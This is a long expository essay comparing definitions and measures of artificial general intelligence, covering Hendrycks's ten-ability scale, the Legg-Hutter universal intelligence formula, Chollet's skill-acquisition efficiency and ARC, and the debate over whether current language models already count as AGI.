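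Another weakness of borrowing tests from psychology is that abilities found together in people may not occur together in a machine. A person who can follow a complicated film can nearly always recall the gist of it the next day, so a tester who has seen the first ability can usually assume the second. But GPT-5 earned ten points for reading and writing and none for storing new memories, a combination that would be very surprising in a person. Morris and colleagues had warned that tests made for people may not be valid for computers. Testing each ability separately, as Hendrycks and colleagues do, reduces this danger, but only for the abilities on their list.

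Hendrycks and colleagues list scores for only these two models on the project's website, so there are no official scores for the models of 2026. In the paper, they judged a score of 100% unlikely within a year.

### What 90% would mean

Suppose a future system is perfect in nine of the ten abilities and gets nothing for long-term memory storage. Its total is

9 × 10 + 1 × 0 = 90.

A system that earns nine points in each of the ten abilities also scores 90, with a small fault in every one. The first system's only fault is that it forgets each day's work by the next morning, so if a client explains on Monday why she cannot have stairs, it may draw stairs on Tuesday. Hendrycks and colleagues give the same example of a 90% system with no memory storage, call this a form of amnesia, and recommend publishing the ten separate scores along with the total.

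Under this definition, neither system is AGI, because only a score of 100% qualifies. A system can score as high as 90% with a zero in one area, and GPT-5, at 57%, has such a zero. Treating 90% as nearly AGI assumes that the last ten points are much like the others.

Adding up points also treats every ability as equally important. A scholar who has been deaf from birth might lose most of the ten points for auditory processing and end up with a total close to that of the amnesiac system. Yet nobody would think her intelligence less general, and she could do most intellectual jobs, while a person who could form no new memories could hold almost no job. Equal weights are simple, and Hendrycks and colleagues admit that others would be reasonable, but with any weights, enough strength in other abilities will still make up for the missing one.

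Hendrycks and his coauthors compare intelligence to an engine held back by its weakest parts, which suggests a different calculation. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes taking a system's worst result within each family of abilities and requiring a minimum in every family before the system can move up a level. If the minimum on the Hendrycks scale were five points out of ten, GPT-5 would fall short in five abilities: working memory, both kinds of long-term memory, vision and speed. However, somebody has to choose the minimum, and the lowest score can stay the same while everything else improves. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both have a lowest score of zero, although GPT-5 is plainly more capable.

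Researchers also disagree about whether workarounds should count. People who use language models for long projects often make up for the model's missing memory by giving it all the earlier material again. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion" and give no credit for it, because they are testing for the underlying ability. Morris and colleagues hold that only what a system can accomplish matters. By that principle, an architect who looks everything up in her notes is as good as one who remembers it, if their houses are equally good. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that the workaround is expensive and fails on tasks that build up days or weeks of material. If they are right, the two groups should reach the same verdict on long projects and disagree only about short ones.

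### The claim that general AI already exists

In October 2023, the computer scientists Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that the systems of the day had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. They predicted that people would look back on those systems decades later as the first true examples. They based their argument on the models' range, since the models could discuss many topics, carry out many tasks, work in several languages, handle images as well as text, and pick up a task from a few examples. They admitted that the same models invented court cases and made simple mistakes in arithmetic.

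Marcus (2023), in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, placed Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's essay among a long line of premature announcements, going back to Minsky's supposed belief in the 1960s that computer vision could be solved in a summer. Morris and colleagues gave a more useful reply. They agreed that generality is crucial but wanted it paired with a standard of performance, since attempting mathematics shows little if a system is often wrong. They still classed the models that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had in mind as "emerging AGI", so the two sides disagreed less about the models than their titles suggest.

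By 2026 the objection about performance was much weaker, and the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, with Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, made the claim again in a comment in *Nature*. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a report and discussion on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes their informal starting definition: "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". Chen and his colleagues add that there is no exact threshold, though there are clear cases on either side. Humans, for example, have general intelligence, while a pocket calculator does not.

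Chen and colleagues sort their evidence into three tiers, which Erika Johnson describes in an article for the University of California. The lowest is adequate conversation and basic literacy. The next is expert performance, such as winning olympiad gold medals and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields, together with competent practical and creative reasoning. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues hold that the best language models have reached the first two tiers, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

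Much of their case consists of answers to objections. To the complaint that models make things up, they reply that people also have false memories and confident illusions. No individual has mastered every field, so a machine need not either. They argue that a body is unnecessary, because we would call an alien intelligent if we knew it only by radio, and Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not reduce his intelligence. Models mostly act only when asked, but so did the oracle at Delphi, and we would still call such an oracle intelligent if its answers were accurate. Models may need far more examples than a child does, but a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took one year.

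The answer about chess masters is based on the view that general intelligence consists in what a system can do. If that view is right, the answer is a good one, but anyone who thinks general intelligence consists in learning will find that it doesn't address the disagreement.

Several philosophers who discussed the comment at Daily Nous were not persuaded. Daniel Story noticed that Chen and colleagues first define general intelligence by the tasks humans can do, then reject the demand for a body as biased towards humans. If some of those tasks involve controlling a body, they cannot hold both positions without saying which human tasks count. Morris and colleagues avoid this difficulty by excluding physical tasks from the start. Will Conner thought the oracle was a poor reply to people who believe that a generally intelligent system must form new goals when its situation changes. An oracle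 is certainly intelligent in some sense, but the dispute is about whether it is *generally* intelligent.

Tim Maudlin raised the look-up table, as Block had, but he made a stronger point about evidence. He argued that we accept weak evidence of general intelligence in a person because we already know a great deal about people. Little of that knowledge carries over to a language model, so requiring more evidence for a model is not a double standard.

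In a letter to *Nature*, *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) goes further, arguing that we know language models work by statistically predicting the next piece of text, and that this explains their behaviour without any appeal to intelligence. On this view, establishing AGI would require showing behaviour that the known mechanism could not fully account for. But the mechanism of any machine that engineers build will account for what it does, unless they have misunderstood the mechanism. Under this rule, a system could run every business in the country and still not qualify as AGI. Vannacci may be right that prediction is not understanding, but, as with Searle's room, that doesn't change what the system can do.

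### Which tasks, and compared with whom

In *Do we already have AGI?*, also published in early 2026, Benjamin Todd denies that AGI has arrived but accepts that current systems are "impressively general". Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, was answering people on social media who had called Claude Code and GPT-5.3 AGI. He agrees with Chen and colleagues that any cut-off is ultimately arbitrary. He thinks the natural cut-off is the human level, and that it should be based on skilled humans because employers don't hire people at random.

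He relies partly on Morris and colleagues to assess the current state of the technology, remarking that even their 2025 update recognises only emerging AGI. This is weak support, because the update kept the 2023 verdict. His own list of failures is better evidence. At the time of writing, he says, AI systems did worse than nearly everybody at jobs lasting longer than about two days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom, and children could beat them at *Pokémon*. They often failed at simple navigation of websites, fell for scams when put in charge of a vending machine, and misjudged how confident to be in what they said.

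A list like this goes out of date quickly, and some items may already be outdated. But while AI still fails at these tasks, the failures can't be excused on the grounds that no individual can do everything. That excuse works for surgery, which most people can't do either, but almost anyone can do the tasks on the list. It also makes no difference whether the machine is compared with specialists or ordinary people on these tasks, because it does worse than both. The choice of comparison does matter for Todd's other examples, novel research and leading a company, at which AI is weaker than human experts and most people are no good.

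Some people reply that the models are already intelligent enough and lack only the right scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools, keep notes and work through a long task. Todd doubts this, because some of the gaps look to him like gaps in raw ability. He adds that even if only scaffolding were missing, AGI would not exist until somebody built it. This seems right as an answer to whether AGI is here, but it matters less to somebody who wants to know how far off AGI is, since writing the missing software might take a few months.

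Human performance also depends on tools. One reader of Todd's essay pointed out that a mathematician can do far more with pencil and paper than without, and more still with a computer algebra program, so there is no single "human level". Morris and colleagues also ask which tools people should have when they are compared with AI in tests, and suggest allowing the ones they ordinarily use. A self-driving car, for example, should be compared with drivers who have the usual safety aids, since those are the drivers it would replace. By that rule, the human level rises whenever people get better tools, including better AI, so a system rated competent one year could lose that rating the next without getting worse.

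Todd's list also includes an inability to learn from experience over more than about a week, the most he thought a model could then keep in context, and none of these adjustments removes that failure. He expected newer models such as GPT-5.4, with suitable software around them, to improve on GPT-5's score, especially in memory, but not to reach 100% in every ability. David Duffy, another participant in the Daily Nous discussion, compared the memory problems of language models with Korsakoff's syndrome, which leaves patients unable to remember new events. He did not think such deficits show that someone lacks general intelligence. He is surely right about the patients in the ordinary sense of the term, but they would still fail Nilsson's employment test because almost all jobs require remembering things from the day before.

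## Ability to learn new tasks as the criterion

The memory loss in Korsakoff's syndrome matters much more under the learning criterion than to someone who judges generality by range, who would count it as one gap among others. Under the learning criterion, what a system can already do is at best evidence that it can learn. The engineer who distrusts the house system would be more impressed by a program that had no information about buildings in January and drew passable floor plans in March.

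Almost any program that adjusts itself learns something. A spam filter, for example, adapts to its user's mail. So a definition based on learning has to specify what a system must be able to learn, and preferably how quickly and from what starting point.

### Voss and Wang

Voss (2002), in *Essentials of general intelligence*, defines general intelligence as the skills, not specific to any field, that a system needs to acquire knowledge and abilities in a wide range of fields. The distinguishing feature of such a system is its ability to acquire, improve and sensibly apply knowledge and skills, however few it has at the start. He also requires the learning to be autonomous, goal-directed and adaptive. The system must learn from what it senses and from its own experiments, select what to learn according to its goals, and keep adjusting as its goals and surroundings change.

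Autonomy is a demanding condition. Voss remarks that when people select and format the data for a program, they supply some of the intelligence. If the house system can handle a neighbouring town's building code only after its makers collect 3,000 old permit files, clean them up and retrain it, then by Voss's standard its makers have done part of the learning.

Voss treats generality as a scale from fixed, inborn responses, through the flexibility of a dog, to human learning. In his own project, he aimed for roughly the animal level. A machine that learned as well as a dog would score close to zero on most of Hendrycks and colleagues' list and could not fill in a permit form, yet it would be more general in Voss's sense than Deep Blue. He accepts that pursuing generality can reduce performance on a single task. If Deep Blue's designers had also wanted it to learn language, direct air traffic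 and diagnose illness, he writes, it would not have become chess champion, other things being equal.

Pei Wang's definition also specifies the conditions under which a system learns. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) quotes his 1995 version, which defines intelligence as an information-processing agent's ability to "adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources". Knowledge is insufficient when the agent has to act before it knows everything relevant to the problem. Resources are insufficient when it lacks the time or memory to consider every possibility. For example, a thief with a month to open a safe can try every combination, but a thief with ten minutes has to work out which number the owner would have chosen.

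Legg and Hutter object that Wang's condition about resources is either unnecessary or wrong. If every real system has limited resources, a definition need not mention them. If we discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent because they had resources to spare. Legg and Hutter add that nobody would call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human because its brain was smaller. The rat is a good argument against dividing ability by brain size, but Wang did not quite propose that. His condition describes the situations that call for intelligence, and Legg and Hutter come close to agreeing when they say that solving a problem by trying a vast number of solutions might not take much intelligence.

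Wang reports that critics find his approach vague because nobody has fully formalised it. Voss's definition gives no rule for deciding which of two systems is more general. Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that would provide such a rule.

### The formula for universal intelligence

Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg, who had suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" to Goertzel, collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers. They condensed these into one statement that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Then they translated each part of the statement into mathematics.

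In Legg and Hutter's scheme, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number indicating how good the agent's situation is. They use rewards because one cannot explain a task in words to every possible agent, just as a trainer cannot explain a trick to a dog. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and earns a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after some rounds and change its guess.

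The universal intelligence of an agent is

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> × V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>.

The symbols have the following meanings:

- π (pi) is the agent, or more exactly the rule by which it chooses its next action, given everything that has happened so far.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score.
- μ (mu) is one environment, and E is the set of all environments whose behaviour a computer program could describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
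- V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup> is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Σ means that one adds up the results for all the environments in E.

Complexity here means Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object, rather than the object's size. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, whereas a long random string has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can print it. An environment μ has weight 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup>, which halves with each extra bit of complexity.

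Legg and Hutter could not give all environments the same weight, because there are infinitely many. They give more weight to simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Nearly everybody continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, though a longer formula fits those four numbers equally well and gives 58. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well on average under this weighting. The no free lunch theorem, which concerns averages over all possible problems, does not apply to the measure because the weights are unequal.

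Three environments are enough to show the arithmetic. Let their complexities be 1, 2 and 3, so that their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist collects the full reward in the simplest environment and nothing in the other two:

1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 + 1/8 × 0 = 0.5.

An all-rounder collects 0.6 in each:

1/2 × 0.6 + 1/4 × 0.6 + 1/8 × 0.6 = 0.525.

The all-rounder scores only slightly higher than the specialist. With 0.55 in each environment, it would score 0.481 and lose. The specialist does so well because its one environment is the simplest. If it had specialised in the environment of complexity 3, it would have scored 0.125.

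Deep Blue resembles this last specialist, since chess takes many bits to describe and Deep Blue can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter compare it with a basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations. Nine times out of ten it takes the action with the best record, and otherwise it acts at random. This learner would be hopeless at chess, but it scores higher than Deep Blue because it can learn some simple pattern in many environments. That ranking is correct for anyone who thinks general intelligence is about range or learning, even though the basic learner has little practical value.

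### Learning or only breadth?

The formula has no term for learning. The agent's score depends on the reward it collects, so this may just be the range criterion with an infinite list of tasks.

The suspicion is partly wrong, because the agent does not know which environment it is in. For example, two environments of complexity 2 might each allow ten presses of a lever, with every press to the left earning 0.1 in one and every press to the right earning 0.1 in the other. An agent that always presses left collects 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second, so its score is 1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.25. An agent that starts with left and switches after a failure collects 1 and 0.9, so its score is 0.475. Built-in knowledge cannot replace the first press, because the environments look the same until the agent has tried something. Learning slowly also lowers the score, because an agent that took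 five presses to switch would lose the reward for all five.

But suppose a lamp shows red in one environment and green in the other before the first press, and the designer has programmed the agent to press left on red and right on green. The agent then collects the full reward in both environments without learning anything. So the score reflects learning when environments look alike at first, but it reflects only breadth when the agent can immediately tell them apart and has the right responses built in. Since E includes endlessly many environments that begin the same way, no agent could get near the maximum score without adapting.

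Legg and Hutter wanted learning to count as part of intelligence. They criticise ordinary intelligence tests as static because they examine what people know and how they solve one-off problems, and so may underrate someone who learns quickly but had little schooling. They would prefer to give a series of problems with feedback after each. They also consider whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, and think the answer depends on how much time is allowed. Because solving a hard problem immediately depends on experience, and solving it eventually may take only persistence, they conclude that intelligence is the ability to learn and adapt as fast as the problem permits.

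They do not consider how the agent acquired its abilities. They accept that a gigantic look-up table like Block's would be intelligent if it scored highly, because they judge a system by how well it works. An agent that its makers had trained on a million lever games would get the same credit as one that had never seen a lever, if both collected the same reward. The formula leaves out the training that makes the engineer suspicious of the house system.

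### Can anyone use the formula?

No program can calculate K for every environment, because confirming that a program is the shortest requires ruling out all the shorter ones, and some of those may still be running with no way to tell whether they will ever finish. Legg and Hutter admit this but argue that a definition does not also have to be a test. They compare their definition with that of randomness. A truly random sequence has no pattern of any kind, but statisticians can check only for particular patterns. Redefining randomness as passing their checks would be a mistake, since someone could then construct a regular sequence that passed.

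This is a good defence of universal intelligence as a criterion, but it gives the client and the engineer no score to discuss. Legg and Hutter suggested estimating the score by running an agent in a large sample of randomly generated environments. Legg and Veness later proposed a way to approximate the measure in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), but noted that building a practical test from it was not straightforward.

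The weights are a more serious problem. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that. A hundred bits is about twelve typed characters. Nobody could describe the work of a permit office that briefly in any ordinary programming language, so doing that work well would add almost nothing to a system's score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor that produced these weights.

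The weights also depend on the programming language in which one writes the shortest programs, or on what Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. Changing to another language alters every complexity by no more than a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two. But a few bits matter a great deal when each one halves a weight. Take the specialist and the all-rounder again, and suppose that another language still describes the simplest environment in 1 bit but needs 4 and 5 bits for the others. The specialist still scores 0.5. The all-rounder now gets

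0.6 × (1/2 + 1/16 + 1/32) = 0.356,

so the ranking has reversed although neither agent has changed.

In 2007 Legg and Hutter expected the choice among simple reference machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents, but conceded that nobody had found an elegant way to choose one. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that the problem is worse, and call Legg-Hutter intelligence "entirely subjective". They also describe reference machines that cause drastic misbehavior in AIXI, the incomputable theoretical agent with the highest possible score.

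*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes the dependence explicit. Its version of the measure includes a prior, the probability one gives to each environment before seeing any evidence. The most intelligent agent is the one that would do best on average if those probabilities were correct. That is useful to know about an agent, but two people with different priors could rank the same agents differently, and there would be no mathematical way to decide which of them was right.

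### Chollet's definition

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then at Google, takes account of the preparation that Legg and Hutter leave out. He defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much skill a system gains on a range of tasks relative to what it started with and what it had to be shown. He wanted a definition that would direct research towards flexible systems, and does not claim that his is the one true definition. The paper also introduced ARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles meant to put the definition into practice.

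For a single task, leaving aside the weighting of different tasks, the definition comes to

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience).

Priors are the information relevant to a task that a system contains before training. If the task is to check staircases, a table of permitted stair heights counts as a prior, but a collection of recipes does not. Experience is the relevant information that the system receives during training and has not yet absorbed. Examples that repeat what a fast learner already knows therefore don't count as experience for it, but they do count for a slow learner that still needs the repetition.

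Generalisation difficulty is how far the new situations go beyond those the system and its makers prepared for. Chollet takes the shortest program that gets every training case right and measures how much one would have to add to it, even using everything built into the system, to get a program that handles the test. He expresses this as a fraction between 0 and 1, which is 0 if the shortest training program already handles the test.

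Chollet gives an example with points on a line. A system learns that the point at −0.75 is "false" and the point at 0.15 is "true". One of the shortest rules that fit both points is that positive numbers are true. The rule fails when a point at −0.1 is also true. A longer program that kept both earlier points and copied the label of the nearer one would have labelled the new point correctly. Chollet concludes that being ready for an uncertain future requires keeping information that seems useless at the time. This is hard to reconcile with Legg and Hutter's reliance on simplicity, although a single example cannot show which assumption works better in general.

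Suppose two systems learn to judge from a drawing whether a staircase complies with a town's building code. Both end up judging 95% of new drawings correctly, but one needed 20 marked drawings to reach that accuracy and the other needed 10,000.

Chollet measures experience as information and does not simply count examples, so the quick system is not automatically 500 times as efficient. Suppose that each began with a tenth of what it needed, giving priors of 0.1, and that the quick system's experience was 0.4. The slow system's experience was 4.9, which can exceed 1 because it had to meet the same information again and again. Let the generalisation difficulty be 0.5 for both, which is generous to the slow system, since 10,000 drawings would leave fewer surprises. As their skill is equal, one can compare the rest of the expression:

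quick system: 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.4) = 1

slow system: 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 4.9) = 0.1.

The quick system is ten times as efficient. But the number of examples alone can be a misleading measure of efficiency. If the quick system's makers had built most of that town's code into it, its priors might be 0.9, its experience 0.05 and the remaining generalisation difficulty 0.05. Its result would then be 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.05. That is half the slow system's result, even though it needed only 20 drawings.

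Efficiency would not make either system general. A program that could learn any board game from five examples, but could learn nothing else, would be extremely efficient and still quite narrow. Chollet therefore ties every measurement to a scope, the set of tasks that a system can learn to do well enough, and reserves "generality" for a scope like that of humans. He would not call even a robot that passed Wozniak's coffee test general, because he thinks the test shows flexibility within only one area of activity. He also rejects Legg and Hutter's single scale for all possible agents, because he thinks human tasks are the only scope we can currently assess meaningfully. The learning criterion still requires someone to decide which human tasks to include and how much weight to give each, a problem that Morris and colleagues left open.

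Chollet's measure also has the problem of calculation, since he defines priors, experience and generalisation difficulty by the lengths of shortest programs, just as Legg and Hutter define complexity. He recommends comparing only systems with similar priors, because measuring priors in full is generally impractical. He counts built-in knowledge of the world against a system, but not built-in knowledge of how to learn, which he regards as part of intelligence itself. He admits that the boundary is partly subjective and that the brain's navigation machinery could be put on either side. The same machine could therefore look more or less intelligent depending on where one drew the boundary.

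### How developers can buy skill

Chollet insists on efficiency because, he argues, a developer can give a system as much skill as desired at a known task, by building in the solution or supplying enough training data, without making it any better at handling anything new. In the simplest case, a program stores many situations with the correct response to each, and responds to a new situation as it would to the most similar stored one. If the developer can generate unlimited examples, as with a video game, such a program will eventually play very well.

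His real example is OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat some of the best human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found within days how to beat it reliably. It could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters out of more than 100.

Chollet argues that skill misleads people about machines because in humans it does indicate a general ability to learn. Researchers once expected that a machine would need a human player's general abilities to play chess well, but engineers found shortcuts. Chollet attributes the intelligence to those engineers, and says their programs are no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof.

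He does not think a longer list of tasks solves the problem, because developers who know the tasks in advance can prepare a system for each one. He advises leaving acquired abilities, such as reading and writing, out of tests of generality and focusing on the abilities that let a system learn new skills. Following this advice would remove at least two abilities from Hendrycks and colleagues' list, general knowledge and reading and writing, which together account for 19 of GPT-5's 57 points.

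Skill at a known task therefore does not prove an ability to learn. The argument does not rule out that training on large amounts of data could produce this ability, and Chollet accepts that it might. In 2019 he considered the deep learning systems of the day, large networks trained on data, little better than the program with the store of examples. That description fits today's language models poorly, since they can learn some tasks from a few examples in a request. Testing for this ability requires unfamiliar tasks, because a model could do equally well on familiar ones without it.

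### If only the results matter

Many users would reply that it doesn't matter to them how many examples a system needed to learn a task. A client who wants a house and a permit does not care whether the system learned to design houses from 20 drawings or 10,000. Chen and colleagues made the same point with their example of two chess masters.

The reply is correct for a fixed task, as Chollet concedes. He writes that performance is the right measure when people only want the system to handle the task as originally specified. Inefficient learning may not even be expensive. If each marked drawing costs £5, the slow system's training costs £50,000, but its makers pay this only once, and it comes to 50 pence per customer if there are 100,000 customers. If the slow system were slightly more accurate, customers would be foolish to choose the quick one for its intelligence.

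The reply fails when the task changes. Suppose the town rewrites its rules on staircases and both systems have to start again, learning from new applications, which arrive at a rate of 400 a year. The quick system has its 20 drawings in less than three weeks, while the slow one must wait 25 years for its 10,000. Even a user who cares only about results has to care how quickly a system learns, because the slow system's results are bad for those 25 years. Learning speed also matters in a small town that has never issued 10,000 permits, and in any work where a learner's mistakes are dangerous.

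People who care most about results therefore have reason to judge a system by its range of tasks when the work is stable and well documented, and by its ability to learn when the work is rare, new or likely to change. Even when learning matters more, they may want a different kind of efficiency from the one in Chollet's formula. He lists several others, which take account of the computing power, time and energy that learning uses and the risks it involves. If examples are free but computing is expensive, a system that needs few examples but weeks of calculation may be the worse choice.

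Efficiency is also no use without enough skill. A system that reaches 60% accuracy after five drawings and never improves has learned quickly, but no permit office could rely on it. Chollet therefore compares systems only at a skill level they can all reach, and treats the highest level each can reach as a separate property. Users will want to know both, which may be why *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his definition, takes a middle position. One of its speakers doubts that everything we mean by intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, but finds it hard to deny that it is one way intelligence shows itself.

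## Which kind of learning counts, and how it is tested

People call a child intelligent because she learns quickly, even if she can't do much yet, and an expert intelligent because of what he can do, even if he has learned little in years. Drexler (2019) uses this contrast in *Reframing Superintelligence* to argue that "intelligence" mixes up two properties, learning capacity and competence. He criticises the usual definitions of superintelligence, including one of the oldest, which describes a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being. Drexler reads this as a definition of competence alone, though one could answer that learning is itself an intellectual activity. He thinks confusing the two properties does little harm when we talk about people, in whom they are closely intertwined, but leads to serious misconceptions about machines.

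To separate competence from learning, Drexler imagines an expert who produces brilliant solutions but can no longer form long-term memories because of a drug or a neurological defect. We would still recognise her intelligence, so competence can exist without ongoing learning. He adds that this separation is standard practice in AI, since each released version of a system can be a "fixed, stable software object". Such a system could serve a million customers for a year without changing.

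It is less clear that his expert has stopped adapting. Suppose she is a structural engineer, and a client tells her his plot lies over an old mine shaft. She asks questions, sketches a foundation, changes it when she hears the shaft is flooded, and has a sound design by noon. The next morning she remembers neither the shaft nor the client. But during the conversation she took in new facts, dropped a plan that didn't fit them and solved a problem that was new to her. People with severe amnesia can often follow a conversation like this while their attention holds.

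The expert in Drexler's example is therefore competent without lasting memory, but can still adapt in the short term. Without that ability, the expert could not use what the client had said a moment earlier, and so could not understand the client's problem. This is consistent with Drexler's claim, which is only that competence does not require *ongoing* learning. But it counts against the inference that a system with fixed parameters cannot adapt.

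Drexler, too, writes that general intelligence requires an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, but he says the system that uses a capability need not be the one that acquired it. A developer can pool the experience of many copies of a system, train an improved version centrally and send it to every user, so machines can download what people would have to teach one another.

### Three kinds of learning

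Training before release changes a model's parameters, and these changes last and reach every user. In-context learning improves a model's performance within one session, using the material it is given and leaving its parameters unchanged. Continual learning also happens during use, but it lasts from one session to the next.

An architects' office might have its own odd system for numbering drawings. A model could know the system from training only if its training data included the office's files. It could learn the system in context if somebody pasted in the office manual, but it would need the manual again the next day. A continual learner would number the drawings correctly without reminders after a few weeks of corrections.

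Some techniques fall between these categories. In test-time training, a program trains briefly on the examples in the task it is about to attempt, so its parameters change during use, but usually only for that task. Other software saves a model's notes as text and gives them back to it in later sessions, so the system may improve from one session to the next even though its parameters stay the same. Much of the debate has been about whether using saved notes this way is continual learning or a substitute for it.

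Today's systems benefit from training before release, and the experiments below show that the best of them also learn a good deal in context. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the model writes private reasoning before it acts during long tasks in ChatGPT and in Codex, the company's coding agent. This reasoning stays in the conversation history, and when the history grows too long, a summary replaces it. So the system keeps what it learns about the task as text. GPT-5 scored zero for lasting memory on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, and the systems of 2026 still rely largely on saved text to remember things long term.

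### The case that models must learn on the job

Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, calls the lack of continual learning "a huge bottleneck". Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, had spent perhaps a hundred hours trying to build small tools for its post-production with language models, and found it hard to get ordinary humanlike labour out of them. According to TBPN Digest's *Dwarkesh Patel* (2025), a summary of an interview, he attributes this to models resetting with every session, which prevents them from accumulating improvement from feedback. An employee is usually much better at her job after a hundred days, whereas a model that resets keeps starting from the same point.

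A developer might respond by training the model in advance for everything the job involves. In a later essay, quoted in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel observes that AI companies were doing this on a large scale, paying suppliers to build practice environments in which models learn to navigate a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argues that if models will soon learn on the job by themselves, this preparation is pointless, and if they won't, AGI is not imminent. He adds that people do not have to practice in advance on every piece of software they might use.

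The first half of the dilemma is overstated. People go to school before they learn on the job, and a model with thorough preparation might learn faster once it started work. The second half depends on the criterion for generality. Someone who judges generality by the ability to learn would not call a model general if it needed special preparation for each program, however many programs it had mastered. Someone who judges by range could reply that enough preparation would make a model general, although Patel might then ask how anyone could prepare a model for the habits of a particular office.

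Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a related complaint in a November 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, saying that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Poor generalisation is a separate problem from forgetting. A system could keep every lesson permanently but apply each one only to cases very like the original, and lasting memory would then help it much less than it helps a person. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists continual learning, data efficiency and generalisation as separate obstacles, and claims that language models have made no progress on any of them. The results of 2026 make that claim very hard to defend for generalisation.

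The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts the diagnosis but not Patel's practical conclusions. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, he argues that models stuck at roughly their 2025 level, without continual learning, would still transform the economy because people would reorganise work around what the models can do. He may be right, but transforming the economy would not show that the models are general, since the economy also reorganised around the loom, a narrow machine.

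### Long contexts and written notes

The best reply to Patel is that a model does not need to change its parameters if it has access to the relevant experience. The simplest way to provide that access is a longer context, meaning more text that the model can take into account at once. TBPN Digest reports, however, that Patel thinks going from 2 million pieces of text to 1 billion is not economically feasible without a new architecture. Language models usually compare each piece of text with all the earlier ones, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. A text 500 times as long therefore requires 500 × 500 = 250,000 times as many comparisons.

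Written notes avoid most of that burden. A person who has worked in an office for a year remembers very little of what was said there word for word, and a model might likewise manage with twenty good pages instead of a full transcript. But the model then depends on the quality of its notes. Whatever it leaves out is lost, and a wrong guess that it records as fact will mislead it later. *Continual Harness*, a write-up of a program that plays puzzle games, describes a partial remedy for wrong guesses. Each entry in the program's memory has a confidence level from 1, for an untested guess, to 5, for a rule that play has repeatedly confirmed.

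Notes can even carry knowledge from one model to another. Bedi (2026), in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, reports that an agent running on GPT-5.6 won every level of 25 public puzzle games, and that Gemini 3.7 Flash then scored 96.42 out of 100, without retraining, by using manuals that GPT-5.6 had written. However, Bedi was promoting his company's software, and following a manual for a game is much easier than working it out without one.

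Some lessons are also hard to write down. An editor who has cut two hundred interviews can tell which ninety seconds will make a good clip, but a newcomer following her written rules would probably choose worse clips than she does. Patel's case is strongest for these skills. Notes are a serious substitute for facts, preferences and procedures, which make up much of office work. A fair comparison would put a system with notes and a new employee in the same job for three months and measure how much each improved, but the best available evidence comes from tasks that take people minutes.

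### What an ARC task looks like

Most of that evidence comes from ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles that grew out of Chollet's 2019 paper. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, now runs it. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In a made-up example, the first grids contain blue outlines, some closed and some with a gap, and the second grids are the same but with every closed outline filled in yellow. The test grid has outlines of other shapes, and the test-taker must fill in the closed ones.

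Each task has its own rule, so remembering the answers to other tasks should not help, and a handful of examples is far too few for ordinary training. The puzzles are meant to require only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as basic geometry and the idea that objects persist, so a player with no schooling should be at little disadvantage.

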